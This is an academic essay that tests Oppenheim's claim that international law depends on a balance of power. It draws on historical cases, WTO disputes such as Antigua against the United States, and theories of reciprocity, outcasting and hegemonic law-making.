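Oppenheim cited the times of Louis XIV and Napoleon as proof that international law needs a balance of power. The two cases support different parts of his argument, and neither supports all of it.

Under Louis XIV, the rules that failed were mainly those protecting territory. From 1679 his special courts, the Chambers of Reunion, awarded him land along the border of the Holy Roman Empire on the basis of old feudal claims. In 1681 his troops took the city of Strasbourg in peacetime. The emperor was fighting the Turks, who besieged Vienna in 1683, and in 1684 he agreed to a truce that let Louis keep these gains for twenty years. The emperor then began to win against the Turks. Between 1688 and 1697 he fought Louis alongside England, the Dutch, Spain and Savoy, and Louis had to give back much of what he had taken, though not Strasbourg.

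France's strength stayed about the same throughout these years, but the share of their power that other states could turn against it changed. Louis expanded when that share was low and retreated when it was high, as the coalition mechanism predicts. He was not omnipotent, however, since his neighbours could force him to hand back territory. His reign therefore shows what can restrain a leading state, but not how a dominant one would behave.

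The law as a whole did not collapse either. Oppenheim himself says it progressed between 1648 and 1721. For instance, states came to recognise a belligerent's right to stop and search neutral ships, and began to accept in practice that the high seas were free.

Napoleon came much closer to dominance. Oppenheim writes that he was for some time "the master of Europe, Russia and England excepted", and that he created and abolished states as he liked and gave orders to kings. On land, the most basic rules failed, those protecting the independence of states and the inviolability of their territory. In 1804 his soldiers crossed into Baden, which was at peace with France, and kidnapped a French prince, the Duke of Enghien. A military court then had him shot. In 1810 Napoleon annexed Holland, whose king was his own brother.

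The coalitions against Napoleon failed repeatedly, for reasons already discussed. When French troops marched through neutral Prussian territory in 1805, Prussia moved towards joining Austria and Russia. After Napoleon beat those two at Austerlitz, Prussia accepted Hanover from him instead. Russia became his ally in 1807, and in 1810 the Austrian emperor gave him a daughter in marriage. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia did not all fight him at the same time until 1813, and they then won within a year.

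At sea, however, France and its opponents were both responsible for what Oppenheim calls "partial lawlessness". Britain and Russia forbade all navigation with French ports in 1793, hoping to starve France into submission. France replied by ordering its fleet to capture neutral ships that carried provisions to enemy ports or carried enemy goods. Napoleon declared a boycott of British goods in 1806, and Britain blockaded the ports of France and its allies.

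An unresolved contest explains these breaches better than dominance does. They began six years before Napoleon took power and twelve years before the battle of Trafalgar gave Britain command of the sea. France, the weaker naval power, broke the rules too. And in 1856, when Britain still had the strongest navy, it signed a declaration that protected enemy goods on neutral ships. The war with France gave Britain a reason to ignore neutral rights, and its naval strength meant the neutrals could not defend them. Russia, Sweden, Denmark and Prussia formed a league to try in 1800. Britain attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen the following spring, and the league fell apart after the Russian tsar was murdered.

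The same doubt extends to some of Napoleon's breaches on land. He annexed Holland partly because Dutch merchants were evading his boycott. Throughout his rule there was an undefeated great power on his borders or across the Channel, so nobody knows how he would have treated the law once he felt safe. The case fits the effectiveness claim reasonably well but the existence claim badly. Oppenheim predicted in his first moral that without a balance no rules would have any force, yet he wrote that even at the height of this disorder the law of nations "seemed partly non-existent".

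### How often balances form

Kaufman and colleagues tested whether balances of power restore themselves, as Oppenheim's two examples of victorious coalitions might suggest. Their book has eight case studies from outside modern Europe, where the theory originated, including Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Chinese states before unification, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Waltz's theory predicts that power in such systems will normally remain divided between two or more major states, but Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

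They define hegemony as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others, and count a system as hierarchical once a single state dominates most of it. This is broader than dominance as used here. They count Rome as a hegemon, although the Parthian Empire to its east never obeyed it. Some of their hegemons may have been leading states whose strongest rivals could still hurt them. Still, rulers in the middle of such a system would have taken little comfort from a distant empire's independence.

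Free-riding and bribery account for part of this record. Kaufman and colleagues also point to how well a conqueror can govern. An empire grows stronger with each conquest if it can tax and recruit in the provinces it takes, but may grow weaker if it must garrison them. New powers from outside a system can restore a balance that its original members have lost, as when Europe drew in Russia and later the United States. A system that covers the whole planet has no outside powers to draw in.

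Even in Europe the record is mixed. *Correspondence* (1995), an exchange in the journal International Security, credits the historian Paul Schroeder with evidence that states do not balance in the aggregate. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances over five centuries and found frequent balancing in Europe. Their earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), reports that great powers systematically combined against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leaders. This makes the two findings easier to reconcile, since it implies that most states were not balancing most of the time.

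States combined much less against the leading sea power. Levy and Thompson found that in the global maritime system, higher concentrations of power went with fewer and smaller opposing coalitions, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. They explain this by arguing that sea powers want access to markets more than other great powers' land. The finding is awkward for Oppenheim's thesis. If states do not combine against a leading sea power, either the law of the sea has been very weak for five centuries or something other than coalitions has supported it.

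*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009) reviews four books and concludes that they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. It also distinguishes theories of why states balance from theories of why power ends up balanced. This distinction helps Oppenheim somewhat, because his thesis requires only that no state be able to overpower all the rest. Distance, rebellion or uneven economic growth could keep a state from gaining that ability when coalitions fail.

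This research makes Oppenheim's thesis less reassuring, though none of it tests whether law needs a balance of power. If he was right, international law depends on a balance that much of the world has often lacked, and that Europe maintained with the help of newcomers and a great deal of fighting.

### When balancing breaks the law

Governments have often maintained the balance by violating the rights it is supposed to protect. The partitions of Poland are the standard example. Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, and Prussia wanted a share of whatever the others gained. In 1772 the three powers settled the matter by taking almost a third of Poland, which had attacked none of them, and pressed the Polish parliament into ratifying the loss. Prussia signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790 but joined Russia in a second partition three years later. A third partition in 1795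 ended Poland's existence as a state.

A balance of power among large states can fail to protect a small one. Suppose three large states hold 40, 30 and 25 per cent of all power and a small state holds the remaining 5. Any two of the large states can defeat the third without the small state's help, so none of them needs it as an ally. If they divide it among themselves and end up with 42, 32 and 26 per cent, any two can still defeat the third, and the balance is as secure as before. Rulers called this practice compensation, and it let each of them grow without alarming the others.

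The partitions of Poland followed from an ordinary balancing calculation, even though Friedrich Gentz, a strong admirer of the balance of power, condemned them as an abuse of it. A rule against conquest that protects small states therefore needs support from something other than balancing, or from great powers that see those states' survival as important to their own.

Preventive war raises a different difficulty, because the illegal act may be necessary. In 1807 Britain feared that Napoleon would seize the fleet of neutral Denmark and use it for an invasion. It demanded the ships, bombarded Copenhagen when the Danes refused, and took the fleet. Vattel had denied that a neighbour's growth alone justifies war, and Denmark's power was not growing. Oppenheim discusses the episode under self-preservation, which he regards as "an excuse for violations", meaning that the act remains a breach but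 the danger excuses it.

Such an excuse is weak because the government that wants it also decides whether it applies. Intervention has the same weakness. The allies who fought over the Spanish succession believed they were protecting the liberty of Europe, and in doing so they claimed a say in who could be king of Spain.

Since 1945 the UN Charter has ruled out most of these methods. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force in other cases. A war to stop a rival from growing stronger is now illegal, and so is a partition that compensates three powers at the expense of a fourth.

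The ban also covers force that an injured state uses to enforce a right. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain then swept the channel without Albania's permission. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions but also held that the minesweeping violated Albanian sovereignty. The court treated as unlawful a kind of self-help that Oppenheim's generation had taken for granted.

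Some lawyers doubted in advance that such a system could work. *International Law and the Balance of Power* (1943), an editorial comment in an American law journal, reports that Herbert Briggs questioned whether international law could succeed as a "series of prohibitions against the power politics of states". The Charter seems to sharpen Bull's paradox, since it forbids much of what governments once did to preserve the balance.

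Defenders of Oppenheim's thesis can fairly reply that the Charter forbids only some of the means of balancing power. States may still arm themselves, form alliances, refuse to sell advanced technology to a rival unless a treaty obliges them to, and fight together once the rival attacks one of them. The coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 lawfully did what Oppenheim's mechanism requires. The ban on conquest may even help coalitions to form, since an invasion is easier to recognise than a danger that may never materialise, and governments spend less time arguing over who the offender is.

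States can also use the law as an instrument of balancing. Christopher Layne, an American political scientist, describes "soft balancing" as the use of diplomacy, international institutions and international law to constrain a hegemonic United States and deprive its actions of legitimacy. *Restraining Great Powers* (2020), a review of T. V. Paul's book of that name, explains that states might choose such means because norms against military expansion, strong institutions and the superiority of the United States made a military alliance against it less attractive than obstructing it. Critics whom Kaufman and colleagues cite reply that this is ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. The objection matters here because soft balancing cannot replace the coalition in Oppenheim's argument. It can discourage a breach by a state that cares about legitimacy, but stopping a state that does not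 care requires stronger means.

The more serious gap in the lawful methods is that force may become legal only after a rising state is too strong to defeat. A state might increase its share of all power from 30 to 55 per cent in ten years through its own industry, without attacking anyone. At the start, the other states could defeat it with half their power, but they would have no legal ground for using force. By the time it attacked and gave them that ground, they would together hold only 45 per cent. Their only lawful way to avoid that position is to keep pace during the ten years by copying what made the state strong. Kaufman and colleagues note that such reforms hurt influential groups at home, which gives those groups strong reason to resist them.

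## Reciprocity between unequal states

Coalitions against a strong state form slowly and often fail. Yet governments deliver one another's mail and admit one another's airliners every day because they want the same in return.

Like Bull, many theorists doubt that such bargains can bind a much stronger state. *Imperial International Law* (Krisch 2004) quotes the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who argued that no great power would bind itself to strict norms that others could use against it. A simple calculation shows when this doubt is justified.

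### When a breach does not pay

Suppose a state can make a single gain, *g*, by breaking a rule. Other states retaliate by withdrawing a benefit worth *L* to it in every later period. Governments usually give losses less weight the later they come, so each loss is multiplied by a discount factor, *d*, for each period of delay. If *d* is 0.9, a loss of 10 next period counts as 9 today, and a loss of 10 in two periods counts as 8.1.

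The future losses are then *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* and so on, which adds up to *L*·*d*/(1 − *d*). The state complies if

*g* ≤ *L*·*d*/(1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is nine times *L*. The figures below are illustrative and assume a gain of 10.

| Loss per period (*L*) | Total discounted loss | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | Complies |
| 1 | 9 | Breaks the rule |
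| 0.1 | 0.9 | Breaks the rule |

A patient state is fairly easy to deter, since an annual loss of one-ninth of the gain is enough. But inequality can push *L* below that. If a small country buys a thousandth of a large one's exports, losing that market will hardly affect the large country, but the small one might be ruined if the large one closed its own market. Under the same treaty, the weak party may face a loss of 4 and the strong party a loss of 0.1.

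*L* measures dependence rather than weakness, and a powerful state can still depend on others. A great power has embassies in nearly every capital, and many small states could arrest its diplomats or seize its airliners, ships and investments. Norland had far more warships than any of its neighbours, but it depended on them for grain.

The calculation also depends on how long a government expects to need the other states. If a state would lose 4 a year but expects to stop needing the others after three years, its discounted loss is only about 9.8, so it breaks the rule for a gain of 10. A rising state may therefore stop complying some time before it stops needing the others.

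The formula also assumes that the others will retaliate. Retaliation usually hurts the retaliator too, because a country that shuts out foreign goods makes its own consumers pay more. If carrying out a threat would hurt the weak state more than the strong one, the strong state may not believe it, and *L* is then close to zero whatever the treaty permits.

### Coordination rules and tempting rules

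Inequality matters much less for rules that nobody gains by breaking. Governments divide the radio spectrum so that their stations don't interfere. A state that broadcasts on its neighbour's frequency spoils both signals. Here *g* is zero or negative, so the state complies even if nobody could retaliate.

Strength affects which coordination rule states adopt. Krisch observes that where states merely need to coordinate, they often settle on a dominant power's position without much negotiation. But once they have settled on it, the dominant power has the same reason as the other states to keep to it.

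A rule may stop being one of pure coordination when a government wants something different. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio stations for decades because it wanted its citizens to hear nothing on those frequencies. It therefore stood to gain by breaking the rule against interference.

Fishing quotas, tariff limits and the ban on taking territory all forbid such gains. Each state does best by breaking the rule while the others keep it, but all are better off if everyone complies than if nobody does, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. These rules need a threat behind them, and the threat weakens as *L* falls.

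Even so, a rule that applies equally to everyone may suit the strong. Krisch argues in reply to Schmitt that formal equality often leaves room for norms that serve superior powers. The freedom of the high seas, for instance, lets every country send a fleet across the ocean, which most benefits the countries that have fleets. A strong state will keep such a rule for its own benefit.

Oppenheim predicted that no rules will have any force without a balance of power. His prediction is therefore wrong about coordination rules, but it is more plausible for rules that states are tempted to break. For those rules, the question is whether weak states can make strong ones comply.

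### Antigua against the United States

A dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) comes close to a direct test. The WTO rules on complaints that one member has broken a trade agreement with another, and members cannot refuse to be sued. If the losing state does not comply, the complainant may ask for permission to suspend some of its own obligations towards that state. Wood and Wu (2019) point out that this leaves it to the complainant to threaten a state that ignores a ruling.

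Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, licensed companies that offered online gambling to Americans, and the United States tried to prosecute such foreign suppliers. Antigua complained in March 2003. A chronology by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, records that Antigua won before a panel in 2004 and, on narrower grounds, on appeal in April 2005. The appeal judges held that the United States had promised full access to its gambling market and that three federal laws broke that promise. They accepted that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but its defence failed because it had not shown that it applied its bans equally to foreign and domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races.

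The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and in March 2007 another panel found that it had not. Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year. The United States had said it was prepared to pay $500,000, according to Education International's *U.S. Faces Penalty in GATS Gambling Dispute* (2008). The WTO arbitrators' decision, *United States* (2007), set the figure at $21 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of Antigua's claim.

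Much of the gap came from different assumptions about what the United States would have done to comply. Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened its whole online gambling market. The United States called this "extraordinarily unrealistic" and said it would have opened only betting on horse races. A majority of the arbitrators adopted the narrower assumption.

Antigua also had to find something to retaliate against. It bought about $102 million of services a year from the United States and could in principle have restricted $21 million of them. But it argued that this would do little harm, if any, to American companies, while its own consumers would have to find replacements at uncertain cost. The WTO arbitrators allowed it to seek permission to suspend American intellectual property rights instead. With that permission, it could let people in Antigua sell American films or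 software without paying the owners, which would hurt Antiguan consumers much less than losing services.

The United States responded by trying to withdraw the promise it had broken. The US Trade Representative announced that once the country had changed its list of commitments, the dispute would be "moot" and Antigua would have no basis for retaliating. WTO rules allow a member to withdraw such a promise if it compensates the other members affected. In December 2007 the United States agreed on compensation with the European Union, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua.

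In January 2013 the WTO authorised Antigua to suspend US intellectual property rights. According to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), Washington warned that suspending them might further hurt trade relations between the two countries. Antigua threatened to go ahead unless it had a settlement by the end of 2016, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Antigua gives US new ultimatum in gaming dispute* (2016). The deadline passed without a settlement, and Antigua did not carry out the threat.

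The sum in dispute kept growing. *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) put it at about $200 million and the American offer at about $2 million. In 2018 Antigua's ambassador, Ronald Sanders, cited $315 million, or $21 million a year for fifteen years. He said that total was over a quarter of his country's annual output. Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it* reports a later official estimate of around $500 million.

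The WTO never ordered the United States to pay any of these sums. It only permitted Antigua to retaliate, and Antigua has not done so. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reports that the American ambassador Dennis Shea told the WTO in 2018 that its rules did not provide for monetary payments, and accused Antigua of making "extreme demands". But in 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers so that Brazil would not retaliate over illegal American subsidies. Brazil had permission to retaliate on a much larger scale, and its economy was big enough to make the threat believable.

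Other governments have criticised the United States over the Antigua case. When the WTO discussed it in 2023, a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries complained that non-compliance by the world's largest economy undermined the system, and India and China were among those urging a settlement. The United States replied that it would work with Antigua if the effort was genuine, according to Antigua News (2023). *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the United States was still refusing to pay.

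*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) attributes Antigua's restraint partly to the small award and partly to the country's dependence on the United States, which supplied 58.2 per cent of its imports in 2007, took 23.5 per cent of its exports and provided regional security. Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, told the United Nations that the American economy was 20,000 times larger than his country's (WIC News, *Browne*, 2018). The authorised loss of $21 million is about a millionth of American annual output, and because Antigua never imposed it, *L* in the formula was in practice zero.

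The formula even overstates Antigua's chances, because it assumes a single gain, while a government that keeps an illegal ban in force benefits every year. If both the gain and the loss recur, the state complies only if the yearly gain is no more than *d* times *L*. With *d* = 0.9, the offender must then lose more from retaliation each year than it gains from the ban.

The case fits the equality claim fairly well. Antigua had the same right to sue as any other member, and it won, but it could not enforce the ruling. The United States is a leading state, not a dominant one, so this inequality arose while a balance of power existed. A balance among the great powers does not make a bargain between one of them and a small island equal. China and the European Union could have put pressure on Washington, but they had little reason to do so for Antigua's sake.

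### Other trade disputes

One long-running case about gambling may be weak evidence about strong states in general. Kucik's *The Crisis in Geneva* uses 25 years of data on WTO disputes to show that other members had sued the United States 154 times, more than they had sued the European Union and China combined. The United States lost 89 per cent of the time, close to the average of 92 per cent for all members. The judges show no obvious favour to the strongest state, but similar loss rates don't prove equal treatment, because governments choose which cases to bring. The rates also don't show whether the loser complied.

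The record of compliance is mixed, even when the complainant is rich. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) lists rulings won by Japan, the European Union, Korea and China that the United States had not fully carried out, including two that date from 2000 and 2001. The United States had carried out parts of these rulings, for example by revoking duties on Korean washing machines in 2019.

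At the same meeting, the United States complained that the European Union was still delaying approvals of genetically modified crops. It also welcomed Indonesia's promise, made in a trade agreement with Washington two months before, to change import rules condemned in an earlier ruling. The United States thus obtained the kind of compliance from a weaker state by bargaining that Antigua could not obtain from the United States with a ruling.

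The threat of large losses can work quickly. In 2003 the European Union won a final ruling against American steel tariffs and prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American exports. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. Some weaker states have succeeded too. Costa Rica won a ruling in 1997 against an American limit on its underwear exports, and the United States let the limit expire the following month. In 2001 the United States removed a limit on cotton yarn from Pakistan within weeks of losing, though it also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Neither limit was worth much to the American economy, so *g* was small.

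All these cases are consistent with the formula, but they do not show how much power matters. If weak states avoid court when they expect a strong opponent to ignore the ruling, the recorded disputes overstate weak states' chances against strong ones.

Delay may also favour the strong. *Analysis of Wealth Disparities in WTO Disputes* (2011) points out that the WTO offers no remedy for past harm, so a respondent almost always wants to delay the outcome. Suppose retaliation would cost a state 2 a year. The discounted loss is 18 if retaliation begins next year, which is enough to deter a breach worth 10, but only about 7 if it begins in ten years, which is too little. Antigua waited almost ten years after its complaint for permission to retaliate.

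The United States has since made the delay potentially endless. It has blocked the appointment of appeal judges for so long that the WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear cases. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes this as a six-year blockade. The United States says it is blocking appointments because the judges were making new rules that Congress had not approved. A state that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges, which stops the ruling from taking effect. Weaker states can do this too, as India and Indonesia have, but the United States was able to create the option for everyone.

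### Exclusion from the benefits of cooperation

Antigua had to retaliate alone, but a group of states can impose a larger loss than any one member could. If each small state's retaliation would cause the offender a loss of 0.1 a year, twelve of them acting together would raise *L* to 1.2 and the discounted loss to 10.8, which is just enough to deter a breach worth 10.

Yale professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro built a general account of law enforcement around this possibility. They call it outcasting, which means "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They reject the view that real law needs officials who can use force, arguing that medieval Iceland had law without a police force and that the Catholic Church enforced its law by excluding people from the community. In *Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011), a short statement of the theory, they insist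 that outcasting involves much more than shaming.

Outcasting can also enforce rules for which retaliation in kind makes no sense. If a country releases gases that destroy the ozone layer, its neighbours gain nothing by releasing more of their own. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members may trade certain substances only with one another. A member that exceeds its limits can lose its trading rights, and all other members must then stop trading those substances with it. The Council of Europe can likewise suspend a state that defies its human rights court.

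States have to design such penalties carefully, because withdrawing a promised benefit would normally be a breach in itself. Hathaway and Shapiro warn that too much outcasting could destroy the cooperation it is meant to restore. They think this helps explain why most such systems require a ruling before anyone may retaliate.

Outcasting requires only that the participating states control something the offender wants, whereas the military coalition in Oppenheim's argument must be stronger than the offender. Governments that would never risk a war may agree to stop buying oil or issuing visas. But free-riding remains a problem, because each state that excludes the offender gives up trade with it.

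Hathaway and Shapiro accept that outcasting favours the powerful. The more a state contributes to a system, the more the other members lose by excluding it, so they may prefer to overlook its breach. A rule that only the injured party may retaliate makes this worse, as Antigua found. They also concede that exclusion works poorly when the offender can ignore it. A port can order an unsafe oil tanker not to sail, but if the crew sails anyway, somebody has to stop the tanker by force.

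### The sceptical account of custom

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, doubt that customary law restrains states much. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), they examined neutrality in war, diplomatic immunity, the capture of merchant ships as prizes, and jurisdiction at sea. They concluded that most of the supposed rules reflect a coincidence of interest, with each state doing what it would have done anyway. For instance, a navy may spare enemy fishing boats because they are hardly worth capturing.

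They attribute some of the remaining rules to repeated dealings between pairs of states, to which the compliance formula applies, and others to coercion, which they compare to a monopolist selling at a loss to drive out a rival. A strong state may spend more on punishing a weak one than the dispute is worth, because other weak states will then concede without resisting.

On this account, custom depends on whether each state in a pair can hurt the other, and little on a balance of power among all states. A small country usually cannot hurt a large one.

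The argument depends heavily on what counts as an interest. If a state has an interest in avoiding retaliation, and other states retaliate because they recognise a breach of a rule, the rule has affected the state's conduct even though it acted selfishly. Custom helps governments that have never discussed a problem agree on what to treat as a wrong. Self-interested states can also cooperate in groups larger than two. In the example of the twelve states, they succeed by jointly making a threat that would fail if any one of them made it alone.

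It is less clear that uninvolved states will join in, and here the sceptics have a point. Many governments spoke up for Antigua, but none withdrew a benefit from the United States on its behalf. WTO rules would have barred them from doing so over this dispute, which suggests that better-designed rules might achieve more. But states wrote the existing rules themselves and chose not to oblige one another to help.

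### A state that needs little from others

Once Norland has its new ships and grows its own grain, other states have almost nothing to withhold from it through outcasting. Hathaway and Shapiro make this point about Burma (Myanmar), which had become so isolated that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw. But Burma was weak, so its neighbours did not have to fear it as Norland's would.

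Goldsmith and Posner's theory leads to much the same prediction. Norland would keep to its radio frequencies and to any other rule that suited it. It would take as much herring as it liked, and it might force its neighbours to respect their own quotas, leaving more for it to catch. Treaties among the neighbours could survive because those states would still depend on one another. This is evidence against the existence claim, but it supports the effectiveness claim for tempting rules, unless Norland has another reason to comply, such as a wish to appear legitimate.

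Few states are that self-sufficient, and partial dependence protects some rules better than others. If the neighbours can still inflict a loss of 2 a year on Norland, the discounted loss is 18, which deters a breach worth 10 but not one worth 100. Reciprocity is thus best at preventing small breaches, and coalitions rarely form against those. If Norland had its new ships but still bought its grain abroad, it would have good reason to respect its herring quota but much less reason to respect its neighbours' borders, since conquest would also give it the grain.

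## How the strongest states have shaped and upheld the law

The strongest state of the day has often drafted the rules, paid for the institutions and punished offenders, though Oppenheim saw an over-powerful state mainly as a threat to law. If much of international law developed this way, inequality of power among states may hinder the law less than his thesis suggests, and the law may even depend on that inequality.

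### Grewe's ages of international law

Wilhelm Grewe, a German diplomat and legal historian, organised the modern history of international law around leading states. His *Epochs of International Law*, completed in 1944, describes a Spanish age (1494–1648), a French age (1648–1815) and a British age (1815–1919). According to the review essay *China, Anti-hegemonism, and the Scope for International Law* (2026), the latest edition continues with a transition under Britain and the United States together, and then an age of American and Soviet rivalry that ended in 1989.

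*The complexities of foundational change*, by Grewe's English translator, Byers, summarises how Spain, France and Britain each changed international law. Spain reworked ideas of justice and universality to justify its conquest of the peoples of the Americas. France, whose strength lay on land, developed the modern concept of borders and the concept of the balance of power. Britain made new rules on piracy, neutrality and colonies.

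Grewe meant that the leading power took part in every legal debate of its age and that other governments had to argue against its ideas, not that it got whatever it wanted. Spain lost some of those arguments. It held that discovering a territory outside Europe was enough to own it, and that a state could own the high seas. Spain had discovered more than its rivals and had the strongest fleet, so the two rules together would have let it shut them out of much of the world. The British, French and Dutch replied that only effective occupation gave a state title to land, and according to Krisch, this view eventually won. The seas also became free, but only after Britain, by then the leading sea power, had itself defended Spain's position that a state could own them.

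All three led other states without dominating them, since each had rivals that could do it serious harm. Britain's leadership never extended to the European continent, as Detlev Vagts points out in *Hegemonic International Law* (2001). Grewe's history therefore refutes the idea that law grows only between equals, but not Oppenheim's thesis, which did not require equality. The Spanish case lends that thesis some support. Spain failed to establish its rules because other states were strong enough to settle land it claimed and sail seas it wanted to close. If nobody had been able to resist, discovery might well have become a legal basis for claiming land. A balance of power may thus affect the content of the law, even if the law could exist without one.

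### Why a strong state uses law

Even a state that usually gets its way has practical reasons to work through law. Krisch takes three from the political scientist Lisa Martin. Setting a general rule takes less effort than bargaining with every government over every case. Weaker states that had some say in a rule are more likely to keep it without coercion. And because law changes slowly, a rule that a state obtains at the height of its power may protect its interests long after its power has declined. Krisch adds that law can make a strong state's position look legitimate.

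These benefits come with limits on the strong state, because other governments take part in making the rules and the rules normally bind it too. *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (Krisch 2005) describes four ways strong states deal with this problem. They use existing law where it suits them, reshape it to rank them above others, withdraw from the parts that constrain them, and replace it with their own domestic law. Krisch calls these states dominant, but his main cases (Spain, Britain and the United States) were leading states in the sense used here.

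### Using the law: Britain and the slave trade

Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, describes how British abolitionists used petitions, pamphlets, speaking tours and sugar boycotts to build support for ending the slave trade, until Parliament banned it in 1807. But foreign slavers could take over the business that British ships gave up, so Britain wanted the right to stop and search foreign ships in peacetime. The law allowed this only in a few cases, chiefly against pirates.

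Britain first sought a general rule allowing navies to seize slave ships. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna declared the slave trade repugnant to "the principles of humanity and universal morality", and Britain argued that navies could therefore treat slavers like pirates. British judges did not accept this. In 1816 a British patrol vessel captured a French slaver, the *Louis*, off West Africa. The following year Sir William Scott, the admiralty judge in London, returned the ship to its owners, ruling that no state may search another's ships on the high seas in peacetime.

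Several international conferences between 1817 and 1822 achieved little, so Britain approached governments one at a time and did far better. Krisch considers this typical. Weaker states can combine against a strong one at a conference, but in a bilateral negotiation each faces it alone.

A slaver could evade the treaties by hoisting the flag of a country that had not signed one. Britain then claimed a right to board any ship to check its flag. France responded by refusing to ratify a treaty it had already signed, and the United States protested so strongly that it came into open confrontation with Britain. In 1858 the House of Commons conceded that in peacetime "we had no right of search, no right of visitation whatever".

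Britain was more willing to use force against weaker states to suppress the slave trade. When Portugal failed to police its ships, the British navy searched them in ways that no treaty allowed. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized slavers there, and Brazil passed an effective ban within months. By the time the Brussels Act of 1890 created a joint system against slavery, Britain had secured through treaties with most maritime states much of what it had failed to establish as a general rule.

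Britain thus overrode the rights of Portugal and Brazil, which were too weak to hurt it, but gave way to the United States and France. This is what we would expect if the effectiveness claim were true. The *Louis* is evidence against the claim. When Scott ruled, the British navy had no equal and allied troops, some of them British, were occupying part of France. He nevertheless protected a French ship in a trade that his own government was trying to end. No foreign navy forced him to do so, though this was a single judgment and British merchants also benefited from a rule against peacetime searches.

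The campaign also shows a limit of the mechanisms that Oppenheim's defenders rely on. Reciprocity could not have enforced a ban on the slave trade, since a government cannot retaliate by trading in slaves itself. No coalition was likely to form, because the trade did not threaten any great power. The patrols depended on one rich state that had a large navy and was willing to pay for them.

### Reshaping the law: rules for outsiders

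Strong states once openly wrote their superiority into treaties. In an 1803 treaty, several Indian rulers promised to remain in "submission and loyal obedience" to the British East India Company. Few governments would sign such a text today, and Krisch argues that hierarchy now takes less visible forms, such as a small group that sets standards for everyone else.

The rules against money laundering are an example. In 1990 the Financial Action Task Force, a body made up mostly of rich countries and based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), issued forty recommendations on how governments should police their banks. The recommendations are not legally binding, and most countries had no part in writing them, but the task force still checks whether non-members follow them. In 2001 it listed seventeen countries and territories outside the OECD as uncooperative and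 called for countermeasures against three. Governments in the Caribbean, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region set up their own bodies to apply the rules.

A government can refuse, but its banks may then lose business in the world's largest markets. It keeps its formal right to consent, but that right loses most of its practical value. This kind of inequality does not require a dominant state. Some thirty states produced it together, so a balance of power among them would not have protected the countries outside the group.

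### Withdrawing: the law of naval war

Britain was the strongest opponent of wider rights for neutral shipping in the nineteenth century, because it was more often at war than neutral and used its navy to cut off enemy trade. It signed the Paris Declaration of 1856 only after long negotiations. In 1909 ten naval powers agreed in London on a fuller code covering matters such as blockade and the seizure of cargoes bound for an enemy. The House of Lords blocked the code, which never came into force. When war came in 1914, Britain applied it with its own changes, then abandoned it in 1916.

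Withdrawal of this kind breaks no law, since every state may decline a treaty. The French lawyer Michel Cosnard, whose argument Byers summarises, says that a state which stays out of a treaty places itself "beside international law", not above it. That is correct as a matter of legal form, but in practice an equal right to refuse gives the strongest state something close to a veto. A code of naval war protects hardly anyone if the state with the largest navy stays out, while Luxembourg's absence would make little difference.

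### Substituting domestic law: Cuba, drugs and Belgium

Krisch regards the use of domestic law as the characteristic part of the pattern and the part that other writers overlook. A state that finds international law too constraining still needs a way to set rules for other states. Its legislature can do this without their consent, and its courts can apply those rules.

In 1996 the United States Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which allows Americans whose property Cuba confiscated after its revolution to sue foreign companies that use it. International law did not clearly forbid anyone to use such property, so Congress in effect made a rule for companies around the world. The European Union brought a case at the World Trade Organization and forbade European companies to comply with the act. American presidents of both parties then suspended the right to sue until 2019.

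Poorer countries had less success against a similar measure. Congress also required the president to certify each year whether other governments met American standards in fighting the drug trade, and those that did not risked sanctions. The standards went well beyond the international rules of the time. Many Latin American states changed their laws to meet them, and international organisations later adopted some of the same rules. Domestic law can therefore lead to new international law as well as substitute for it.

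Smaller states use this method too. Belgium once allowed its courts to try war crimes committed by anyone, anywhere. When people filed complaints against American officials, the United States threatened in June 2003 to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. Belgium narrowed the law within two months.

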